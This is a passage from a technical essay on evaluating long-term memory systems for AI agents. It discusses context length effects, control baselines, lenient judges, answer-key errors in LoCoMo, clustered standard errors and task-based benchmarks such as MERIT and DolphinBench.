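- *p_exh* is the share of runs that exceed the budget, even if their final answer is correct.
- The *breakdown point* is the smallest tested number of added sessions at which Pass@B is below a threshold, set at 70%.

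Every run falls into exactly one of three groups, so Pass@B + p_wrong + p_exh = 1. Suppose six of ten runs answer correctly within two calls and one answers incorrectly after one call. Two more answer correctly after four calls, and the last answers incorrectly after five. Then Pass@2 is 60%, p_wrong is 10%, p_exh is 30% and P90R is 4. Ordinary accuracy, which ignores the number of calls, is 80%.

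The main comparison is between two systems that store memories as graphs. HippoRAG searches its graph in a single call, while LiCoMemory lets the agent make several. Both ran with three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Model | System | Pass@2, none added | Pass@2, 400 added | p_wrong, 400 added | p_exh, 400 added | P90R, 400 added | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HippoRAG | 78.2% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 0% | 1 | 100 |
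| | LiCoMemory | 53.5% | 52.2% | 9.2% | 38.6% | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | HippoRAG | 82.6% | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0% | 1 | 100 |
| | LiCoMemory | 78.6% | 78.5% | 5.8% | 15.7% | 4 | over 400 |
| Qwen3-235B | HippoRAG | 84.8% | 68.8% | 31.2% | 0% | 1 | 300 |
| | LiCoMemory | 81.4% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 2 | over 400 |

HippoRAG's score fell by 16 to 20 points as the history grew, entirely because of wrong answers. Each call returns 12 passages, chosen from more sessions as the history gets longer. LiCoMemory's score fell by at most 1.3 points. It scored only about 53% with the smallest model, but the longer history did not cause this, because 37.2% of its runs exceeded the budget even when the history contained only evidence.

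Adding the first 100 irrelevant sessions took HippoRAG with Qwen3-32B below 70%, which accounts for at least 12.6 of the 19.1 points it lost in total. This step also took the history from pure evidence to 1.6% evidence. Having to search at all therefore hurt this combination more than going from 100 irrelevant sessions to 400.

Results for the other systems varied widely. With Qwen3-235B, the simple text retrieval in OpenClaw fell from 74.0% to 69.5% on a smaller set of 200 queries, while MemOS-Tree, a version of MemOS, fell from 68.4% to 26.6%. With the two smaller models, MemOS-Tree scored below 3% after 400 sessions. The way the agents called MemOS here probably contributed to these low scores, since MemOS had the best score on LifeBench, where the histories are over three times as long.

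On LoCoMo, the scores for HippoRAG and LiCoMemory dropped by only 0.7 to 3.2 points, and each score had a margin of error of up to six points. The size of the effect therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the system.

The margins of error for LongMemEval may be too narrow. They assume 2,000 independent queries per condition, but LongMemEval has only 500 questions. If the queries are variants of those questions, a margin of two points could be about four. The wider margin would not explain a drop of 16 to 20 points, but it matters for scores close to the threshold.

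### How the two-call budget and the 70% threshold affect the conclusions

With Qwen3-8B and 400 added sessions, the better system depends on the budget.

| System | Two calls | Three calls | Five calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| LiCoMemory | 52.2% | 53.6% | 63.1% |

HippoRAG never makes a second call, so a larger budget doesn't help it. LiCoMemory gains almost 11 points because many of its longer runs end in correct answers. The budget counts only the agent's calls, so a system can do a lot of work inside one call without using more of the budget. A limit on time, tokens or money would better reflect a product's real constraints.

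Shao and colleagues let every run finish and then counted the calls, so the agents did not work under this budget. In an earlier set of runs, a lower step limit kept Qwen3-8B within two calls, and LiCoMemory's Pass@2 averaged 61.5% across the five history lengths. They then raised the limit to six steps and repeated the runs that had used exactly two calls. Pass@2 fell to 52.8%, although the share of correct final answers rose by 1.7 points. The smallest model's low score thus comes partly from letting it search beyond two calls and then counting those runs as failures. An agent that had to answer after two calls would probably score higher.

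With a 70% threshold, small differences in score can produce different breakdown points. HippoRAG with Qwen3-235B scored 68.8%, plus or minus two points, after 400 added sessions, so its true score may not be below 70%. At an 80% threshold, LiCoMemory with Qwen3-32B would fail with no added sessions, while all six combinations would pass at 400 sessions if the threshold were 50%.

The breakdown point also doesn't distinguish a low starting score from a decline. LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B has a breakdown point of 0, although its score hardly changed. Designers should base the threshold on what users need, set it before running the test, and publish the score at every length.

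### Finding the evidence and using it

Even a model that finds the evidence in a long text may reason less well with it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by splitting short problems into evidence and a question and putting irrelevant text between them. The model had to recite the evidence and question word for word in one run and solve the problem in another.

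The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and adding three of 50 listed numbers. With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 points. On the addition task, its accuracy had fallen 59 points by 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score had fallen eight points.

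Du and colleagues then tried less distracting padding. They replaced the essays with spaces, and for the two open models they also *masked* the padding, so the model could not read it but the evidence stayed just as far from the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
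|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
| MMLU | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| HumanEval | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

The open models still lost up to 20 points when the spaces came first and the evidence came right before the question, so distance from the question wasn't the only cause of the drop.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost much less than the open models. The results for a third closed model, Claude, are hard to interpret. Its MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its figures for addition and programming are also identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.

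The recitation test is also limited, because a model that can copy the evidence when asked may still overlook part of it when solving the problem in a separate run. Du and colleagues found more direct support by testing a fix in which the model first recites the evidence and then solves the problem from that recitation alone. At 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could find the evidence, and removing the padding helped the model use it. On a question-answering task from RULER, the same method raised GPT-4o's score by up to four points.

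### Whether newer models show the same effect

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is a poor test of length because it creates long gaps in token numbering that do not occur in training. Liu hid a secret code in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. At the full length, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, found the code in 96% to 99% of cases when it could read the padding, but in only 48% to 54% when Liu masked it. Masking therefore overstates how much length hurts performance, at least for finding a fact.

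Padding with spaces also affects scores. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of ordinary neutral text, and 36.0% with the same number of spaces. Du and colleagues' results with essay padding do not depend on masking or spaces, but the essays themselves can distract the model.

In Liu's other main result, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the padding consisted of sentences giving other codes. Most of the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item, and the text contained no date or other clue to which code was right. The question then had no unique answer, so the result shows the effect of contradictions more than that of distractors. In shorter tests, similar sentences about other items barely reduced accuracy.

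Larger and newer models are less affected on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, rising on some and falling on others. On the 10% of MMLU-Pro questions with the largest declines, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26 points, corrected for random variation. A benchmark with fixed evidence should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction as well as the average.

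The effect is clearer on hard problems. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, both alone and after a long passage of Shakespeare.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
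| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

All five models reasoned for less time and scored lower. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues examined, models mostly cut the checking they did after reaching a first answer. Telling them to think harder did not restore the lost reasoning.

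Length alone can therefore still lower newer models' scores, usually by a few points, depending on the task. The loss is probably small for questions that ask for one stated fact, but it could matter more when the model has to combine many dates or amounts.

### What a fixed-evidence test leaves out

When the evidence stays the same, making the history ten times longer also cuts the evidence density to a tenth, so the results don't show which of the two changes matters. Lengthening the history without lowering its density requires adding evidence, which changes the difficulty in other ways.

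Irrelevant filler is also easier to ignore than the rest of a real user's history, which contains many similar events. Shao and colleagues count a session as irrelevant if nobody marked it as evidence for the question, so some of these sessions may cover a similar topic or even contain unmarked evidence. They didn't control how similar the sessions were.

The added material does not update the evidence. In real use, a longer history usually means that more facts have changed, so the right answer may change too. Shao and colleagues list duplicate, outdated and conflicting evidence, and changed preferences, as separate experiments. A system that keeps its score when 400 irrelevant sessions are added could still answer incorrectly after a user's address changes.

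### A grid that varies length, evidence count and similarity

Whether text length and difficulty vary together can affect the conclusion. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), harder logic problems first came with longer texts. In a regression, length accounted for nearly all the errors (coefficient −1.48) and the number of reasoning steps for almost none (−0.15, not statistically significant). When problems with different numbers of steps shared the same text, both mattered (−0.54 for length and −0.36 for steps).

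Difficulty can also change while length stays the same. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models to find a short run of words in alphabetical order within about 128,000 tokens. In some versions, they added eight runs that each had one pair of words out of order, scattered through the text or clustered near the answer. They found that the arrangement of these near misses had a large effect on frontier models.

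A memory benchmark can vary three factors in the same way. Take the question "How many concerts did I go to this year?" and build eight histories for it:

1. Set the length to 100,000 or 400,000 tokens, with the longer history containing the shorter one.
2. Include two or eight concerts, each described in a separate passage of 500 tokens. For the version with eight, replace filler of equal length so that the total stays the same.
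3. Use only unrelated filler, or replace 20 filler sessions with distractors of equal length, such as a friend's concerts or tickets the user never used.

The number of distractors stays at 20 in the longer history. If it grew with length, the comparison would have the same problem as VoxMem's. The scores below are made up to show how to read the grid.

| Length | Concerts | Evidence density | Unrelated filler only (made up) | With 20 distractors (made up) |
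|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 1% | 92% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 4% | 74% | 58% |
| 400,000 | 2 | 0.25% | 90% | 82% |
| 400,000 | 8 | 1% | 68% | 44% |

The designer can measure each factor's effect by comparing cells that differ only in that factor. Averaged over the four comparisons for each factor, quadrupling the length lowers the score by 6.5 points, adding 20 distractors lowers it by 13.5, and going from two concerts to eight lowers it by 26.5.

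Two rows have an evidence density of 1%, but their scores with unrelated filler are 92% and 68%, so density alone can't predict the score. From the first row to the last, the score falls 18 points when the number of concerts rises to eight and another six when the history gets longer.

The effect of length depends strongly on the other factors, which can't be seen in the averages. Extra length lowers scores by only two points in the easiest combination (two concerts and unrelated filler), but by 14 points in the hardest (eight concerts and distractors). A designer who ran only one of these combinations would conclude either that length hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on which one they ran.

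A real grid should use many questions, with every question appearing in all eight histories. It should also include tests of the model on the two or eight evidence passages alone, because some of the 18-point loss could come from counting errors rather than memory failures. Updates need a separate comparison between facts that changed and facts that didn't.

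## Running baselines and scoring the answers

A memory system can score 75% because it retrieves the right evidence or because the answering model could have guessed most of the answers. Control runs distinguish these cases by keeping the questions, answering model, instructions and judge the same and changing only the material the model receives.

| Run | What the model receives | What the result can rule out |
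|---|---|---|
| No history | The question alone | A low score rules out that the model knew or guessed the answers |
| Full context | The whole history | A score below the memory system's rules out that reading everything would have worked as well |
| Oracle evidence | Exactly the evidence | A high score rules out that the questions are unanswerable or too hard for the model |
| Plain retrieval | Passages of the original text, found by ordinary search | A score below the memory system's rules out that any search would have done as well |

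The no-history and oracle-evidence runs process little text, so they can be done first, while the questions can still be fixed. Each run should be clearly labelled. One public repository claims 481 correct answers out of 500 on LongMemEval, more than any other system. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, found that the system was given the file containing only the evidence sessions. The score therefore comes from an oracle-evidence run and can't be ranked against the scores of systems that had to search about 50 sessions.

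### Keeping the answering model the same

Chanhnourack, who makes the Archivist memory system, prepared a fixed packet of up to 16 sessions for each LongMemEval-S question. About half the packets also included an index of dates and possible answers. Several models then answered the questions from the same packets.

| Answering model | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 479, then 475 |
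| Grok 4.6 | 476, then 474 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 |
| Nemotron, 30 billion parameters | 93 |

The models also ran with different tools and background instructions, and Nemotron's score may reflect a technical fault. Even without Nemotron, the scores differ by up to 43 questions, although the memory system did the same work each time.

A separate comparison measured the memory system's contribution. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 454 of the 500 questions correctly when given at most ten sessions found by plain embedding search, and 474 when given the full packets. With the packets, the model corrected 23 wrong answers but made three new errors. For 18 of those 23 questions, the sessions found by embedding search lacked some of the evidence. Chanhnourack developed the system on these same 500 questions, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

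If a memory system has retrained its base model, comparing it with the original model mixes the effects of retrieval and retraining. Ren and colleagues tested M2A, a memory agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, on MemLens questions whose evidence had been removed. M2A correctly declined to answer 22.7% of them, while the original model declined 81.8% when it read the history directly. These percentages seem to come from only 22 questions, but the gap is large. The original model should therefore also answer from what the agent retrieved, to show whether retrieval or retraining caused the loss.

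### Questions that models can answer without the history

A model may have learned the answers to questions about real people, companies or research during training. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a set of questions that each link three to six facts from scientific papers and Wikipedia. When the questions used real names, frontier models scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 from prior knowledge alone.

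The team then had a language model list the people, organisations, methods, numbers and years in each question and invent a substitute for each. A program applied the substitutes consistently to the question, answer, evidence and distractors. Xu and colleagues write that the no-history score then fell to near zero, but their results table shows this only for the longest chains.

| Facts to link | Questions in the dataset | No history | Keyword search |
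|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 916 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 5 or 6 | 117 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

Three quarters of the questions link four facts. On these, a model with no history still scores 0.29, perhaps because the judge gives partial credit or the wording makes some answers guessable. Keyword search scores 0.56, only about 0.27 higher, so its score overstates what the retrieved text contributed.

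Models are less likely to know invented personal histories in advance, but a model that isn't given the history can still earn points by declining to answer. A model that always declines scores 6% on LongMemEval and 22% on LoCoMo when LoCoMo's adversarial questions are included. Evaluations should therefore report the no-history score separately for each question type.

A filter can remove many guessable questions before the main test. For MemLens, Ren and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 each candidate question without any history and dropped those it could answer from its own knowledge. They then tested the 634 questions that depend on images. With all the evidence, GPT-5.4 answered 93.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4%. When the team removed the images but kept the written facts, both scored below 2%, so almost none of these questions can be answered without the images.

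Filtering questions can also bias a comparison. Xu and colleagues kept a question only if a model scored at least as well with their curated notes as with the long text. This removes the questions on which the long text works better, so a full-context baseline will look weaker than it should.

### When the full-context baseline is incomplete

Test software may cut a history without warning if it exceeds the set length limit. Wang (2026) reports in *Less Context, More Accuracy* that this happened during the development of Engram, an open-source memory system, so the full-context baseline received only the oldest sessions of each LongMemEval-S history. Such a cut is especially damaging for knowledge-update questions, because the current value is in a later session. Wang says that any claim that full context scores only 30% dates from before this error was fixed.

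After the fix, the baseline scored 73.2% and Engram 83.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 14.4 points for the difference. Engram used about 9,600 tokens per question and the baseline about 79,000. The baseline's token count is puzzling because Wang also says the histories are about 115,000 tokens long. A different tokenizer could explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to justify checking the prompts for missing sessions.

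Engram's extracted facts seem to have helped the model more than the removal of distracting text did, although Wang attributes Engram's advantage to the removal. In another run in the same paper, the model received the extracted facts followed by the entire history. It scored 83.4%, almost the same as with Engram alone, even though all the distracting text was still there.

A designer can catch truncation by saving the exact prompt for every question, then checking that it contains the first session, the last session and all the evidence. If some histories don't fit, the designer should label the run as truncated and report how many tokens were kept and which end was cut.

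### Measuring losses in writing and retrieval

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly from the evidence alone but only 60% with a memory system. The 30 lost points could come from what the system failed to store or from what it failed to retrieve. Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, separate the two by adding a run in which the model reads everything in the memory store:

writing loss = score with oracle evidence − score with the complete store

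retrieval loss = score with the complete store − score with the retrieved memories

They tested seven systems on all 500 LongMemEval questions, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as answering models. In the main test, each system could store 5,000 tokens. The table gives averages over the three models for three of the systems. The first keeps the most recent raw text, and the second has a language model summarise each session. The third, which Yu and colleagues designed, has the model write five likely future questions about each session and keep the evidence needed to answer them. Because of rounding, the losses can differ by a point from those calculated from the scores in the table.

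| Store limit | System | Complete store | Retrieved memories | Writing loss | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | Recent raw text | 22% | 18% | 31 | 4 |
| | Summaries | 44% | 38% | 9 | 6 |
| | Likely questions | 49% | 42% | 4 | 7 |
| 20,000 tokens | Recent raw text | 37% | 31% | 17 | 6 |
| | Summaries | 52% | 44% | 2 | 8 |
| | Likely questions | 53% | 46% | 1 | 7 |

With a 5,000-token storage limit, four of the six existing methods clearly lost more in writing than in retrieval, partly because the store could hold only about 4% of a 121,000-token history. With a 20,000-token limit, the summaries lost more in retrieval. Yu and colleagues also conclude that the main source of loss depends on the storage limit as well as the system.

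They also tested the method by damaging the summary system. Deleting a quarter or half of its stored entries raised the writing loss, and replacing its best search results with poor ones raised the retrieval loss.

All the scores are low because the main measure requires an answer to contain the exact text of the answer key. Even with oracle evidence, the average is 53%. The remaining 47% is not part of either loss, and it includes both wrong answers and correct answers worded differently from the key. Measuring answering failures in the oracle-evidence run requires a judge that accepts correct paraphrases.

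The complete-store run works only if the model can easily read the whole store. If a system keeps a million tokens of raw text, the run becomes a full-context test, and errors the model makes because the text is long are counted as writing losses. For large stores, a designer has to search the store for the evidence instead.

### Diagnosing each wrong answer

*EvalMem* (2026) takes this approach and diagnoses each question separately. One check searches the store for the required fact, another looks for it in what the system retrieved, and a third has the model answer from clean evidence. The team ran seven released memory systems on LoCoMo, LongMemEval-S and a new benchmark, DynaMem-Bench. In DynaMem-Bench, each system holds its own conversations with a simulated user. The table gives average shares of all questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. A wrong answer can involve more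 than one kind of failure.

| Dataset | Wrong answers | Writing failures | Retrieval failures | Answering failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 31.9% | 7.7% | 22.1% | 6.5% |
| LongMemEval-S | 26.6% | 8.5% | 18.3% | 5.4% |
| DynaMem-Bench | 39.2% | 9.7% | 25.9% | 5.0% |

Retrieval failures are the most common in all three datasets. This seems to contradict the results with small stores, but the two studies tested different conditions. The seven systems used their own storage methods, without a common 5,000-token limit, so they had less need to discard material and more to search through. The result also fits MemTrace's finding that, for most wrong answers, the evidence needed was still retrievable.

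The retrieval figure is probably too high. On LoCoMo, the stored fact was missing from the retrieved text in 12.0% of questions. In up to another 8.2%, the system retrieved the fact, but *EvalMem* counts a retrieval failure because the fact ranked below fifth place or made up less than 20% of the retrieved text. If a system returns ten passages of equal length and one contains the answer, that passage is only 10% of the text. A model that overlooks it has arguably made an answering error. Without these cases, the retrieval figure would be about 14%, still the largest of the three.

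The diagnosis also depends on how well the checker searches the store. When it searched with only the question, it missed 29.8% of the facts in the store, and each miss would make a retrieval failure look like a writing failure. Searching with the known evidence as well, over several rounds, cut the misses to 4.4%. A designer can measure this error by testing the checker on facts that people have already found in the store.

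Rerunning a model with only the sessions it needs is a more reliable way to find the cause of an error than examining the wrong answer. Ren and colleagues classified 73% of the errors on MemLens's multi-session questions as reasoning errors. When they supplied only the required sessions, accuracy rose to 90–100%, so the models could do the reasoning but had been working from the wrong sessions.

A similar test isolates what a system loses when it rewrites its history. *LAZYMEM* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an AMA-Bench experiment in which models received either the original evidence turns or the memories a system had built from them. The models did substantially worse with the built memories, even though retrieval errors were excluded.

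### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

All these comparisons depend on the answer key being right. In LoCoMo, penfieldlabs counted 99 errors, which affect 6.4% of the 1,540 questions usually used. One answer is a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation only says "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in the text used to search for the picture, and memory systems do not receive that text. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date for "last Saturday", and 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

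A system that answered all 1,540 questions correctly according to the conversations would score 1,441, or 93.6%, under strict marking, because the answer key is wrong on 99 of them.

Some published scores are higher. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists 94.7% for Zep and 96.1% for ZeroMemory, both reported by the vendors. ByteRover has published both 92.2% and 96.1% for its own system. If the audit is right and the vendor used the same questions and answer key, a score of 96.1% means that about 1,480 answers were marked correct, at least 39 of them on questions with a faulty key.

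Differences between systems above 93.6% can't be taken as differences in memory, because systems can't validly earn points above that level with the original key. A score that high doesn't prove cheating, though. A lenient judge may have accepted a correct answer that contradicts the key, or the system's answer may contain the same mistake as the key. A vendor may also have corrected the key or left out some questions.

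Differences in test setup can be much larger. ByteRover's tests gave Zep 75.1% and Mem0 66.9%, while those companies report 94.7% and 92.5%. Mem0 attributes most of the spread to the choice of judge, the answering model and extra processing such as reranking. It says the 66.9% matches an older version of its system.

### Judges that accept wrong answers

Penfieldlabs also tested GPT-4o-mini, the usual LoCoMo judge, with a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions. The answers stayed on the right topic but left out or changed the facts that mattered. With the instructions used in published evaluations, the judge accepted 62.81% of these vague answers, but it caught about 89% of specific errors such as a wrong name or date.

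Vague answers can raise a system's score if the judge accepts them more often than specific wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 70% of the questions correctly. If its other answers are specific but wrong, and the judge accepts 11% of them, it scores about 73%. If they are all vague, and the judge accepts 63%, it scores about 89%. Weak retrieval often leads to vague answers because it finds the right conversation but not the detail.

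Checking that two judges agree will not reveal this problem, because judges that accept the same vague answers also agree with each other. Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini mark the MemLens answers again and found a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The marks therefore depend little on which of the two judges is used. Because both judges could still be accepting the same vague answers, Ren and colleagues also compared the marks with those of three people.

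Testing the judge on a small set of answers can also miss its errors. In Chanhnourack's earlier full runs, the judge usually had to accept 12 answers known to be right and reject 12 known to be wrong, and it always did. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers would still reject all 12 in more than half of such tests (0.95¹² = 0.54). A useful test needs hundreds of answers, with separate results for wrong names, wrong dates, outdated values, vague replies and correct answers with unusual wording.

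### Marking and answering again

Judges can also give different marks to the same answer. Chanhnourack had GPT-4o mark Claude Opus's 500 saved answers a second time, and three marks changed, moving the score from 479 to 478. When Opus answered all the questions again, eight marks changed and the score was 475. Another system, Chronos, has a published score of 478, which is too close to Opus's scores to show which system is better.

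Changing the judge had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked three of the same sets of answers.

| Answers from | Correct, GPT-4o as judge | Correct, Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, full packets | 479 | 469 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, full packets | 474 | 471 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, plain search | 454 | 454 |

Opus led GPT-6.1 Sol by five questions with one judge and trailed it by two with the other. Full packets beat plain search by 20 questions with one judge and 17 with the other, so that result holds with either judge.

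The reversal between Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol came from the 30 abstention questions, where Sonnet marked 20 of Opus's answers correct and GPT-4o marked 27 correct. A third judge, GLM-5.3, also rejected some of Opus's answers. In three cases, Opus had corrected the question's false premise and then answered the corrected question. The marking instructions should specify whether that counts as abstaining.

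They should also say which part of a reply to score. In a LoCoMo test scored by how many words the reply shares with the answer key, Chanhnourack's full packets scored 2.0 points above the baseline when the whole reply counted, but 0.04 points below it when only the final answer line counted.

### Many questions about few histories

LoCoMo's 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations, and answers about the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If a system confuses the two speakers in one conversation, the mistake can affect many of the roughly 154 questions about that conversation.

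The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the test used other conversations of the same kind. For n questions with m questions per conversation and an accuracy of p, it is approximately:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

Here ρ is the correlation between answers about the same conversation. At 90% accuracy, independent answers (ρ = 0) give a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,540), or 0.8 points. If we assume ρ = 0.05, the term in square brackets is 1 + 153 × 0.05 = 8.65, and the standard error rises to about 2.2 points, as if the test had 178 independent questions.

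The table applies the formula to other designs, with an accuracy of 90% throughout.

| Histories | Questions per history | Total questions | Standard error, ρ = 0 | Standard error, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | 1,540 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 31 | 1,550 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Adding 8,460 questions about LoCoMo's ten conversations would hardly reduce the error, but spreading about 1,540 questions, its current total, over 50 conversations would nearly halve it. With this correlation, LongMemEval's 500 questions give a more precise score than LoCoMo's 1,540 because each has its own history. This assumes that LongMemEval's histories are independent, although some of their filler comes from the same collections.

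The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, which a designer can avoid by calculating the system's score on each of the ten conversations. The standard deviation of those scores, divided by √10, estimates the standard error directly. If the standard deviation is seven points, the standard error is 2.2 points. With so few conversations, the 95% margin is about five points either way, compared with 1.5 points if all the answers were independent.

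Two systems can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same conversations, because a difficult conversation usually lowers both scores. The designer calculates the difference between the two systems' scores on each conversation, then repeatedly draws ten conversations at random, with replacement, to see how much the average difference varies. Chanhnourack did this 10,000 times for the LoCoMo test and found a 95% interval of −1.18 to 1.19 for a difference of −0.04 points. Ten conversations are few for this method, so the interval can be too narrow.

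This calculation needs the mark for each question, so vendors' overall scores aren't enough. A benchmark should therefore require every entrant to publish its answers and marks, labelled by conversation, and the prompts that produced them.

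## Judging what a score says about an agent at work

Even a well-controlled score on LoCoMo or LongMemEval shows only how well a system answers questions about a history, but users mostly give agents instructions. If a user asks an agent to post an update in the team's channel, the agent has to realise that it needs to know which messaging platform the team uses. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) point out in *DolphinBench* that a question such as "What messaging platform does the team use?" removes this step, because the system can see from the question that it needs to retrieve a fact, and which one.

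Question answering still has practical advantages. A factual question usually has one correct answer and costs little to run, and a designer can find the cause of an error by asking the question again with only the evidence supplied. An agent can fail a task because of its planning, tools or caution as well as its memory. Tasks can also be slow to write. *MemoryArena* (2026) reports that senior PhDs spent eight to ten hours on each of its mathematics and physics tasks.

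An agent can score well on recall and still fail to apply what it remembers. Zhang (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, tested BRIDGE, a simple memory system that stores linked notes and searches them by keyword and by meaning. BRIDGE matched the best earlier results on LongMemEval-S and BEAM. Zhang then tested several systems on 100 scenarios that required applying a remembered rule or pattern the request never mentioned. LangMem, which extracts separate facts, was best at applying rules, while BRIDGE was best at continuing patterns. BRIDGE did retrieve the rules, but the answering model often failed to act on them. Presenting the rules more prominently fixed most of these failures. There were only 20 scenarios of each type, but the result held across four domains and three answering models.

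### MERIT and updated facts

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that measures whether remembered facts change what an agent does. Each arc in MERIT consists of four to six related episodes, which are sessions where the agent talks to a simulated user and uses tools that change a database. In a customer-support arc, for example, a customer might agree on a partial refund but ask the agent not to issue it yet, then renegotiate the amount in a later episode. In the *probe* episode, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount, and the agent succeeds only if it refunds the latest agreed amount.

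An automatic *leak check* confirms that the amount is missing from the probe's inputs and from the database when the arc begins. In early runs, some agents issued the refund as soon as they heard the amount, so the later probe counted as a success even though the agent had done nothing in it. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the database reaches the right state during the probe. With both safeguards, agents without memory solved none of the memory-dependent tasks in the pilot study.

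The study covered 23,440 episodes and cost $42.57 in model fees, so task-based tests can be cheap to run once someone has built the environment.

Mishra and Mishra report that when agents correctly retrieved an updated value, they acted on it only 55% of the time. This figure comes from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, using embedding search. The published success rates imply 60 probes with updated facts. The search found the latest value in 55 of them, or 92%, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A benchmark that scored only retrieval would have missed most of the agent's failures.

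The 55% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and it is probably a little low because the checking program missed some values that agents had reformatted. It also reflects how the search presented the facts more than how agents perform in general. The search returned old and new values side by side without showing which was newer. When the same model read the full transcripts in order, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of these probes.

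The main experiment repeated the test with three models. The table shows the range of success on updated facts across the three domains (customer support, IT operations and personal assistance).

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 30–95% | 45–70% | 37–70% |
| Summary rewritten after each episode | 100% | 90–100% | 80–100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100% | 90–100% | 90–93% |
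| Full transcripts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Scores with embedding search also varied widely. In customer support, GPT-4.1-mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% on three randomly generated sets of tasks, so testing on only one set could have led to opposite conclusions, depending on the set.

The labels in the first column are little help in predicting how a particular product would perform. In the pilot, the first summary method cut off old text and scored 0% on updated facts in customer support. When a language model wrote the summaries instead, the score rose to 100%. Mishra and Mishra wrote their own version of every memory type, so the results do not rank commercial systems.

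An agent can also remember a fact and reasonably decline to act on it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the customer-support probes when it read the full transcripts. It quoted the updated refund amount but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was the customer's word. This could be the right decision in a real support job. Running each model with the full transcripts reveals such cases, since failures then cannot come from missing information.

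### DolphinBench and tasks that give no hint

Rathi and colleagues simulated several years of messages from a startup CEO, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager to their agents, with about 500,000 tokens from each person. Each agent writes its own replies as it processes the messages, then attempts 200 tasks per person. In one task, the CEO is out early and asks for a small latte for pickup. The agent has to order from Blue Bottle, because the CEO once mentioned still going there when out early enough.

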